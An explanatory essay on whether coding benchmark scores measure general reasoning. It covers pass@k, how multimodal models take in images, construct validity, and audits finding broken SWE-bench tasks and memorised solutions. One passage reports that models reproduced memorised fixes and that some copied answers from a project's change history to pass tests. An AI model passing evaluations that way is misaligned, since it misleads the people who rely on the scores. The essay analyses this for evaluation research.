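# Do Coding Benchmarks Measure General Reasoning? The Argument, and the Evidence from Visual Reasoning Failures in Multimodal Models

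## How coding benchmarks and multimodal models work

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks in which a language model writes code and software runs that code against tests. Researchers often value these benchmarks for more than measuring programming skill. *HumanEval-V* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2024), which presents a set of programming tasks stated in diagrams, opens its abstract by saying that coding tasks are valuable because they require following instructions, reasoning through complex problems and producing working programs. It calls these abilities "core capabilities for advancing Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means an AI that can match people across most intellectual work, though researchers dispute the exact definition.

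If coding scores roughly measure general reasoning, a model that climbs the coding leaderboards is also getting closer to AGI. If they don't, or do so only partly, they may measure little beyond the ability to write programs. Results on HumanEval-V complicate the claim that coding scores measure general reasoning, because several of the multimodal models tested (language models that also take images as input) wrote decent code from written specifications but failed most of the benchmark's entry-level tasks.

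### Grading by running the code

HumanEval-V takes its format from HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released together with Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. Each HumanEval task gives the model the opening lines of a Python function. These consist of a signature, which names the function and its inputs, and a docstring, a short description in English that usually includes an example or two. One task asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list, and its docstring adds that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. (Python counts positions from zero, so the 5 and the 7 qualify.)

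The model writes the body of the function by continuing the text from there. The evaluation software cuts the output off where the function ends and runs the result in a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits the damage a bad program can do. It then runs unit tests, which call the function on inputs that the task's author chose and compare the returned values with the correct ones. The model is not given these tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. A single attempt by the 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the task about odd numbers with probability 0.17. The probability was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string.

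Running the code replaced the older method of scoring a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Any task has a vast number of correct solutions, and many of them look nothing like the reference. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs from Codex often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. Unit tests accept any program that behaves properly, but they also accept a program whose bug no test triggers, which is why *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) describes this kind of grading as heavily dependent on the quality of the tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

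HumanEval has only 164 problems, which Chen and colleagues wrote by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published problems are easy to find. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021), published the same summer, introduced Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 tasks from crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge. A typical solution is about five lines long. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes in the prompt the three tests that the program must pass, so a model could write code that fits only those cases. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that solutions held up on further tests, with occasional exceptions.

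Each problem in both sets requires writing one self-contained function, while SWE-bench requires repairing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects, along with the fixes the developers eventually adopted. The model receives the report and the whole codebase, 438,000 lines on average, and must produce a patch (a list of edits). Grading again consists of running tests. Some tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and others (a median of 51 per task) check that the patch hasn't broken existing behavior. The developers' fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right lines. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team later released a cleaned-up version,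 SWE-bench Verified, because some of the original reports were too vague and some tests too specific (*Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver*, 2024).

The function-level sets are old for the field, but developers still use them. In *Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026), the Youtu Foundation Model Team included both HumanEval and MBPP in its evaluation of a new multimodal model. In *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Pujar, Ceka and colleagues surveyed research on reasoning about code and found that evaluation relied mostly on a few popular code-generation benchmarks. They think this limits what anyone can conclude about software engineering as a whole, let alone about reasoning outside it.

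### What a pass@k score means

A language model usually picks each next word-piece partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the estimated share of tasks for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The direct way to measure pass@10 is to draw ten programs per task and see whether any passes, but the result varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of programs, n, count the number c that pass, and compute for each task

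pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They then average over all tasks. The fraction has a simple reading. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k programs from the n, and C(n−c, k) of those picks consist entirely of failures. One minus the fraction is the share of picks that contain at least one success. If fewer than k programs failed, every pick contains a success and the task scores 1.

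For a task with n = 20 programs, of which c = 2 are correct, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 18/20, or 10%. There are 184,756 ways to pick k = 10 of the programs, and 43,758 of them include only incorrect ones, so pass@10 is 1 − 0.237, or about 76%.

The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased because any k of the n independent samples are themselves k independent samples, so the average over all such picks has the right expected value. A simpler method uses the 10% to estimate the chance that ten independent attempts include a success, which gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Chen and colleagues show that this method's estimates are too low on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

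The 10% and the 76% describe the same model, task and twenty programs, so scores with different k are not comparable, and a score reported without its k means very little. On HumanEval as a whole, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

A pass@1 score can't be converted into a pass@10 score. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 10% across a benchmark. If one solves a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never, its pass@10 is still 10%, but if the other has a one-in-ten chance on every task, its pass@10 is about 65%. A larger k therefore rewards variety as well as skill. Developers tune for this by adjusting the "temperature", which makes the sampling more random as it rises. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Zhang and colleagues also use different settings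 on HumanEval-V. They compute pass@1 from a single program, generated by choosing the most likely word-piece at every step, and pass@10 from 20 programs sampled at temperature 0.8, so their two columns differ in sampling method as well as in k.

A high k also assumes help that a model doesn't have in practical use. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests choose the best of k programs. They tested a version of Codex that had extra training on standalone functions. With an oracle choosing from 100 samples, it solved 77.5% of HumanEval. It solved 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability, and 37.7% with a single sample. The gap between 77.5% and 44.5% comes from problems where at least one sample was correct but the model's probabilities did not single it out. For an argument about reasoning, pass@1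 seems the fairer measure.

### How an image reaches a language model

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a vector. To take an image as input, it needs the image as vectors too. Most open-weight multimodal models (those whose parameters anyone can download) use a three-part design to do this, which *Hawkeye* (2026) describes as the standard recipe.

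A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, also known as a projector or merger, converts those vectors to the size that the language model uses, and often squeezes several into one. The resulting visual tokens then go into the language model's input next to the tokens of the written prompt, and the model generates text as it normally would. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole arrangement as a chain of functions, which in simplified form is

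output = LM( connector(encoder(image)), embed(text) )

In this design the language model has no other access to the picture. Whatever the encoder and connector drop, no amount of reasoning further on can recover, except by guessing. (Some models, such as Llama 3.2, route the image in through extra attention layers instead.)

A vision encoder from one model can be connected to a language model from another. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 to two text-only GLM models by training only a connector of 50 million parameters. Usually, the encoder and language model are trained too. In *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together on about two trillion more. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3, mix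 images into training from the beginning. The model in *Youtu-VL 2.0* does too, but it still has an encoder, a merger and a language model in that order.

Information can be lost at each stage, and the first loss may come before the image reaches the encoder. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). A diagram 1,024 pixels wide loses two thirds of its width, and small labels may become unreadable. Newer models often accept images at their original resolution, which reduces this loss.

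The next step is compression. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square 56 pixels on a side. A token is a vector of many numbers, so it can retain a good deal of detail. But whether a line touches a circle or stops just short of it may depend on two or three pixels, and that information may be lost. The Qwen team designed Qwen3-VL to also feed features from intermediate layers of its encoder into the early layers of the language model, to preserve fine visual detail.

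Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information the connector loses. For each image, they compared its nearest neighbours (the most similar other images) before and after the connector. In LLaVA and Idefics2, roughly half the neighbours changed, and the connector's output was worse than its input at retrieving pictures of the same bird species. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbours changed, yet the right species was among the top five results 26% of the time using the connector's output, compared with 12% using its input. A large change in neighbours is therefore weak evidence on its own, since it doesn't necessarily mean that information was lost. More convincingly, they also trained a network to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the connector's output, and the patches it reconstructed badly tended to lie in the parts of the image that the models got wrong. When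 LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, several of the patches containing the answer had high reconstruction loss.

Finally, the language model may receive adequate visual tokens but use them poorly. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that traces some failures on basic shapes to the language model rather than the encoder, whose output was apparently good enough. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models gave the same answer to a visual illusion after an edit to the picture changed the correct answer, which suggests that they relied more on familiar text than on the image. A failed program on a diagram task is hard to diagnose because the unit tests give the same result whether the fault lies in perception (extracting what the image explicitly shows), visual reasoning (inferring something the image does not show, such as a rule), or coding.

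### Ablations

Researchers separate such causes with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one input or component to see how much the result depends on it. For example, *Youtu-VL 2.0* and its relatives all keep a vision encoder, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tests what such an encoder contributes. It compares two small models with the same language backbone and training compute, one with an encoder and one without. Without the encoder, the average over visual tests falls from 44.4 to 39.0, while the average over text tests barely changes (49.7 against 50.7). The effect varies widely among the visual tests. The score on a document-reading test drops by about half, from 35.6 to 18.0, while the score on a test of three-dimensional spatial judgement rises slightly.

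*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) concerns models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given token. The measured effect of removing an expert depends on the method. Researchers can delete the expert and send its tokens to the next-best ones, or leave the routing unchanged and set the expert's contribution to zero. Only the first method lets the rest of the model compensate, so a small drop in performance after rerouting may mean only that another expert could do the same job.

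Replacing an input can change more than the factor being tested, as an experiment in the SWE-bench paper shows. Jimenez and colleagues suspected that models were getting lost in irrelevant code. They gave each model the files that the developers' real fix had changed, then cut those files down to the changed lines plus 15 lines on either side. The share of tasks solved rose from 4.8% to 5.9% for Claude 2 and from 1.3% to 3.4% for GPT-4. These gains fit the suspicion, but more than nine in ten tasks still failed, so getting lost was far from the only problem. The shortened files also showed the models roughly where to make the edit. Some of the gain may come from that hint, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of removing irrelevant code.

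Text replacement, an ablation in which a written description replaces the image, requires the same care. Zhang and colleagues ran it on HumanEval-V with descriptions written by people. If a model fails with the image but succeeds with the description, it can write the program once it has the content in words, so its difficulty was in getting from the image to those words. How much of that difficulty was perception depends on the description, which may already include some of the reasoning, as when it says that two lines "would meet outside the circle if extended."

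## The argument that coding tests general reasoning

Zhang and colleagues make the case for coding tasks in one sentence of their abstract. In their introduction, they cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues on early experiments with GPT-4, for the idea that coding is a "testbed" for AGI research. In a revised version of the HumanEval-V paper, they add a reason for asking models for programs instead of multiple-choice answers. They argue that writing a program requires thorough logical thinking and makes a lucky guess unlikely, and that test cases can verify whether the model picked up everything important in the diagram.

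AI companies make bolder versions of the claim. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams. They write that the contest requires understanding a complex problem, devising a logical plan with several steps and implementing it flawlessly, and that many scientific and engineering fields need "the same skills", for instance to design drugs or microchips. They also call the result, along with an earlier one in mathematics, a significant step toward AGI.

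Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Writing a correct program requires understanding the instructions.
2. It also requires reasoning through several steps.
3. So a program that passes its tests shows that the model did both.
4. These abilities are general and not specific to code.
5. They are central to AGI.

Therefore, rising scores on coding benchmarks are evidence of progress toward AGI.

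The word "requires" here could mean that nothing can write the program without understanding and reasoning, or only that people can't. Premise 3 follows only from the first meaning, but everyday experience with human programmers supports only the second. Premise 4 could be false for a separate reason, since a model might reason well about programs but not about contracts or floor plans.

Whether premise 5 is true depends partly on the definition of AGI. If AGI means matching people across most intellectual work, then comprehension and reasoning are surely part of it, but "central" leaves open how much else is. However, the conclusion is only about evidence, which may be slight, so a weaker form of the argument can still hold if passing programs usually reflect reasoning and reasoning about code usually carries over to other tasks.

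### Four readings of the conclusion

People who accept the conclusion can still disagree about whether coding is a necessary part of general intelligence, a sample of it, a predictor of it, or sufficient for it. Each view needs different evidence.

If coding ability is necessary for general intelligence, anything with general intelligence can program. This nearly follows from the broad definition of AGI, since a good deal of intellectual work is software development. Plenty of intelligent people can't program, so the sensible version of the claim is that a generally intelligent system could learn to. A system that everyone accepted as generally intelligent but that failed to learn programming would refute this. On this view, low scores are much more informative than high ones. A pass counts in a model's favour only because other systems fail, so once nearly every new model passes a benchmark,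 passing it is almost no evidence of which of them is close to AGI.

Coding tasks might instead be a sample of general intelligence, as an hour's typing is a sample of a typist's work. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, a classic article on how to justify interpretations of test scores, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain that a tester defending such a claim has to define the whole set of tasks of interest and draw items from it systematically. They call the result content validity.

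Coding benchmarks are far from a representative sample of intellectual work, and they have trouble representing even programming. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 projects, and 46% of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, as Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. A coding benchmark could still be one part of a much broader sample.

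The claim that coding scores predict performance on other tasks needs less support. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests whether workers can manipulate blocks only because the scores predict something else the employer cares about. Evidence that models' coding scores predict how well they do on unrelated tasks would support the claim, preferably with tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the benchmark. A weak correlation, or one that disappeared once developers began training for the coding test, would count against it.

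Shibaev and colleagues looked for that kind of breakdown within programming. They built three sets of tasks from Django's code: writing a method from its description, finishing a half-written method, and repairing a broken one. They tested publicly available models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style problems. Much of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so this training should have helped if it improved programming in general. It produced little or no gain on the Django tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems.

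The result is a reason for caution about narrow training, but it has limits. The models had only 7 or 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer the new tasks in one go, although they had been trained to work step by step with tools. That mismatch may explain some of the missing transfer. Shibaev and colleagues also accept that the case for a real gain is stronger when a developer's new general-purpose model improves on many benchmarks at once, including some unrelated to coding.

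The strongest version of the argument is that skill at coding is sufficient for general reasoning. *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025), a statement from Reflection, which builds autonomous coding systems, comes closest to this claim. The company expects the breakthroughs behind a fully autonomous coder, such as advanced reasoning, to "extend naturally" to other work on computers. A single system that programmed at an expert level but failed at ordinary intellectual tasks would refute the claim. A system trained only on code that learned other kinds of work with little further training would support it.

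Reflection, however, plans to build the coding system first and then use it as a blueprint for everything else. That is a prediction about methods, and it could come true even if coding scores measured only coding. Similarly, good coding systems could speed up AI research and bring AGI closer even if their scores didn't measure general reasoning.

### Construct validity and its threats

According to the five premises, coding scores would predict other things because a shared ability to understand and reason produces both. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures. Researchers have to consider construct validity when no single outcome can serve as the true standard, as is the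 case for general reasoning.

They illustrate the problem with a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if someone calls it a test of anxiety, others could object that it might measure academic ambition instead. A researcher can compare the two explanations by looking at other correlations. If scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

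Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on it. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If it correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, the two share 0.40², or 16%, of their variance (the spread in people's scores), and that part can't be creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a puzzle that requires some creativity, at least 0.60², or 36%, of the variance is plausibly creativity. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%. For a coding benchmark, it is similarly useful to ask how much of the difference between models' scores comes from differences in reasoning.

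*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to language models. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate to some extent (convergent validity), and the correlations should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Likewise, if coding benchmarks measure reasoning, their scores should correlate more closely with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on tests of other abilities, such as factual recall. If they correlate equally with everything, the common cause may be something simpler, such as the model's size or the amount of its training.

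Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two main threats to construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. A HumanEval task gives the model a short, complete description of a small function to write. It doesn't test whether the model can notice that a request makes no sense or decide which of several problems is worth solving, and it involves no pictures.

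The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something besides the construct and can be too low or too high as a result. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. Irrelevant easiness arises when some people already know the material, as when a musician taking a sight-reading exam has already practised the piece. For a language model, a strict output format can add irrelevant difficulty. Irrelevant easiness can come from contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or solutions in the model's training data.

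Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Knowing Python's libraries by heart is relevant to a test of programming but not to a test of reasoning. A developer can therefore legitimately use a benchmark to compare coding assistants, but may be wrong to cite the same benchmark as evidence about AGI.

Benchmark papers often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that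 companies released on their own.

Bean and colleagues examine a case that closely resembles the coding argument: GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems whose creators described it as useful for probing informal reasoning. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They ask for more clarity when people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also recommend finding out how much of the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and how much from logic. Premises 1 and 2 of the coding argument also combine these two abilities in a single score.

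Newer coding benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmarks that appear in developers' reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They found an explicit statement of the target ability for only two of the eight benchmarks they could analyse for this purpose, and had to infer it from the tasks for the other six. Seven of the eight report the share of tasks passed. Berndt and colleagues think such scores may be evidence that a model can implement changes, but don't necessarily establish that it can understand requirements, design a system or review someone else's code. They don't call any of the benchmarks invalid. But if a pass rate doesn't establish whether a model understands requirements, premise 3 needs other support.

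### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) raises an objection that would apply even to a coding test with no leaked answers. He distinguishes intelligence from skill at a task, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level across a range of unfamiliar tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less experience is more intelligent.

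Skill alone is a poor guide to general reasoning because developers can increase it by writing their own knowledge into the system or by adding training data. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table for a video game that stores a huge number of situations, each with a good move. In a new situation, it plays the move stored for the closest match. With enough data it would play very well, but that skill would not help with anything else.

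Researchers once made a similar argument about chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed what playing chess involves for people, including reasoning, search, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers expected a machine to need all this to play at the top level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without these general abilities, and neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to much beyond similar board games.

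Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it. The same is true of programming, so an employer can learn something from a coding interview about how a candidate will cope with other work. The employer may learn less from giving the same interview to a language model that has trained on more code than anyone could read in a lifetime.

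Chollet allows that skill at a task could demonstrate intelligence if the task were a "meta-task", one that consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks. A defender of coding benchmarks can reply that programming is a good candidate, because any procedure a computer can carry out can become a programming task, from working out a tax bill to playing chess. Chollet's own account gives this reply some support. When an engineer writes a program to solve a puzzle from an intelligence test, Chollet places the intelligence in the engineer and not in the program, and the defender can point out that a model that writes code is doing the engineer's part of the work.

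This reply somewhat weakens the comparison with chess, but it works better for programming as a whole than for any particular benchmark. HumanEval and MBPP are fixed sets of problems, and developers have known all of them for years. Chollet makes the same complaint about benchmarks that combine many tasks, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one. The breadth of a programming language also isn't the same as breadth in whoever writes the code, since a Python interpreter can run any of these procedures and isn't considered intelligent for it.

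Coding would work as a meta-task only if the problems were new to both the model and its developers, and the score accounted for how much the model had already practiced on similar ones. For instance, researchers could give models a short manual for a newly invented programming language and count how many examples each needs before its programs work.

Chollet's definition has critics too. Alongside it, he proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tying AGI to such a specific class of puzzle may mean measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead. This is the same underrepresentation problem, and it affects ARC more than his definition.

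There is also the practical objection that someone who defines AGI by the work it can do may not care how a system acquired its skills. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when a known task is the end goal. But most definitions of AGI include work that nobody has specified in advance, and the ability to learn matters a great deal for that work.

### Two models and one sorting task

An example helps to show which premises are doubtful. Suppose a benchmark asks for a function that sorts whole numbers by the sum of their digits, smallest sum first, and keeps numbers with equal sums in their original order. Given 21, 30, 5, 12, 3, it should return 21, 30, 12, 3, 5, because the digits of 5 add up to 5 and those of every other number add up to 3.

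Model A's training data included this exercise many times, and the model reproduces the one-line solution. Model B's training data did not include it. Model B works out that it needs to sort the numbers by digit sum, and checks that Python's built-in sort keeps ties in their original order. Both models write the same line of code and pass.

Premises 1 and 2 describe Model B well. Model A understood the instructions only well enough to match them to something it had stored, and whoever first wrote the solution did the reasoning. So premise 3 is false of Model A, but the score doesn't show this. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises pass@k scores in general for failing to separate memorised patterns from genuine algorithmic reasoning. Shibaev and colleagues see a similar ambiguity in SWE-bench Verified. A high score could come from skill that transfers to other coding tasks,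 skill limited to this kind of task, accidental tuning to the benchmark's format and workflow, contamination, or a mixture of these, and researchers have no standard way to tell which.

More unit tests for the sorting function wouldn't help, because tests can expose a faulty program, but these two programs are identical and correct. Chollet remarks that a sorting algorithm proven correct does not "generalize" to new lists, because nothing about those lists is uncertain. Sorting a million lists correctly doesn't show how the function's author would handle a different problem.

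Changing the task does help distinguish the two models. Suppose the task now requires numbers with equal sums to appear in the reverse of their original order, so the correct answer is 3, 12, 30, 21, 5. Model A may well produce its stored line again and fail. Model B can infer that reversing the list before sorting gives the correct order.

If, to take hypothetical figures, a model that derives its solutions passes 90% of familiar tasks and a model that recalls templates passes 85%, a pass on a familiar task favours derivation over recall by a factor of only 90/85, or about 1.06. If the pass rates on altered tasks are 80% and 10%, a pass favours derivation by a factor of 8. How well premise 3 holds therefore depends heavily on how familiar the tasks are. The contest problems in Lin and Cheng's report support it better than an old public benchmark would, because they were new, although the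 techniques for solving them may not have been.

Real models probably combine both approaches. Model B also relied on memory, since it had to know how Python's sort treats ties, and human programmers often reuse old code. Choosing the right template from thousands and adjusting it to fit takes some reasoning. Model A might also have a template for the reversed version, in which case the examiner would misjudge it on the altered task too.

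The case does not test premise 4. Model B derived a rule about digits from a clear English sentence, but it might fail to derive the same rule from a drawing of numbered blocks with arrows between them.

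## Whether a passing program shows comprehension and reasoning

Model A passes the sorting task by recalling a line of code, which is one way for premise 3 to fail. A program can also pass because the tests are too weak to catch its mistakes, and a model might write correct code without being able to work out what it does. We have good evidence that all three happen, although some of it counts against premise 3 less than one might think from the headline figures.

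### Tests that accept wrong programs and reject right ones

HumanEval has so few tests per problem that faulty programs can pass. In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which generates more tests automatically, and used it to give HumanEval about 80 times as many. Many wrong programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, and some models' rankings changed. When a wrong program passes, the result doesn't support premise 3, because the program doesn't do what the instructions require, but adding tests mostly fixes this problem.

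Tests that reject working programs are common in benchmarks built from real software projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of that benchmark, which OpenAI had helped create. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

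In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation and so ruled out many working fixes. For example, the tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called "get_annotation". The problem description doesn't mention that name, so a model that solves the problem but calls its function something else fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task, based on a fix for three separate bugs in the mathematics library SymPy, describes only one of the bugs but tests for all three.

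The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model often failed them, and a faulty test is one reason a strong model might fail. Faults are therefore probably rarer among the other 362 tasks, for which the audit gives no figure.

These faults make models look worse than they are. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without knowing some hidden detail, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading score of 80.9% was already close to that. Someone who took it to mean that the model fails one task in five would have underrated the model's comprehension.

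OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks drawn from public and private codebases. Within eight months, leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews. In the first, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents with access to the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An independent audit, reported in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable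 tasks at 15–24%.

The benchmark's errors went in both directions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, a model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those had tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A model might also guess the name that a strict test requires, or already know it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the answer from the project's own history of changes.

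### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI's concern about contamination in SWE-bench Verified began when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, need a new parameter named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and included a plan to implement it.

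When a coding task has an arbitrary hidden requirement, understanding the request isn't enough to pass, so a pass suggests that the model relied on memory. A pass is usually taken as a sign of comprehension because a model can pass a fair task by understanding the request.

To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the developers' fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get task-specific details from the other model and could change its approach after each one. One judge model rated how much the questioned model had revealed. In the strongest cases, another checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given away too much.

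All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have worked out. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for a Django login bug after seeing a short excerpt of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a four-line change in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

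These are hand-picked examples, and OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. A model that can reproduce a fix from memory when prompted may also be able to derive it. Still, OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim.

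*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a rough measure of the effect for two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Riddell, Ni and Cohan found in 2024 that performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems that most resembled the training data and those that resembled it least. Contamination may not account for all of that difference, because problems with many near-copies online are likely to be standard exercises, which tend to be easy.

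Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone publishing a score would also report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the benchmark's creators did to limit leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for that part. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

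That second score would be especially useful for premise 3. A model's result on the sound 70% of SWE-Bench Pro would be much easier to interpret than the published average, but OpenAI did not release the labels for individual tasks with its findings. However, a public list of hidden requirements could end up in training data. A publisher could avoid this by releasing the second score and keeping the list private, but readers would then have to trust the publisher.

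### Predicting what a program does

Even if the tests are sound and the model has never seen the problem, it could have assembled a working program from familiar pieces without understanding how they interact. One way to check is to ask the model what a program will do. A programmer who understands a short function can work out what it returns, and CRUXEval, a 2024 benchmark, tests this ability without asking the model to write code.

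CRUXEval has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one version of the test, the model sees a function and an input and must predict the output. In the other it sees the output and must find an input that produces it. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an undergraduate-level programmer should be able to solve every item mentally. A made-up item of the same kind:

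```python
def f(s):
    out = ""
    for i, ch in enumerate(s):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            out = ch + out
        else:
            out = out + ch
    return out
```

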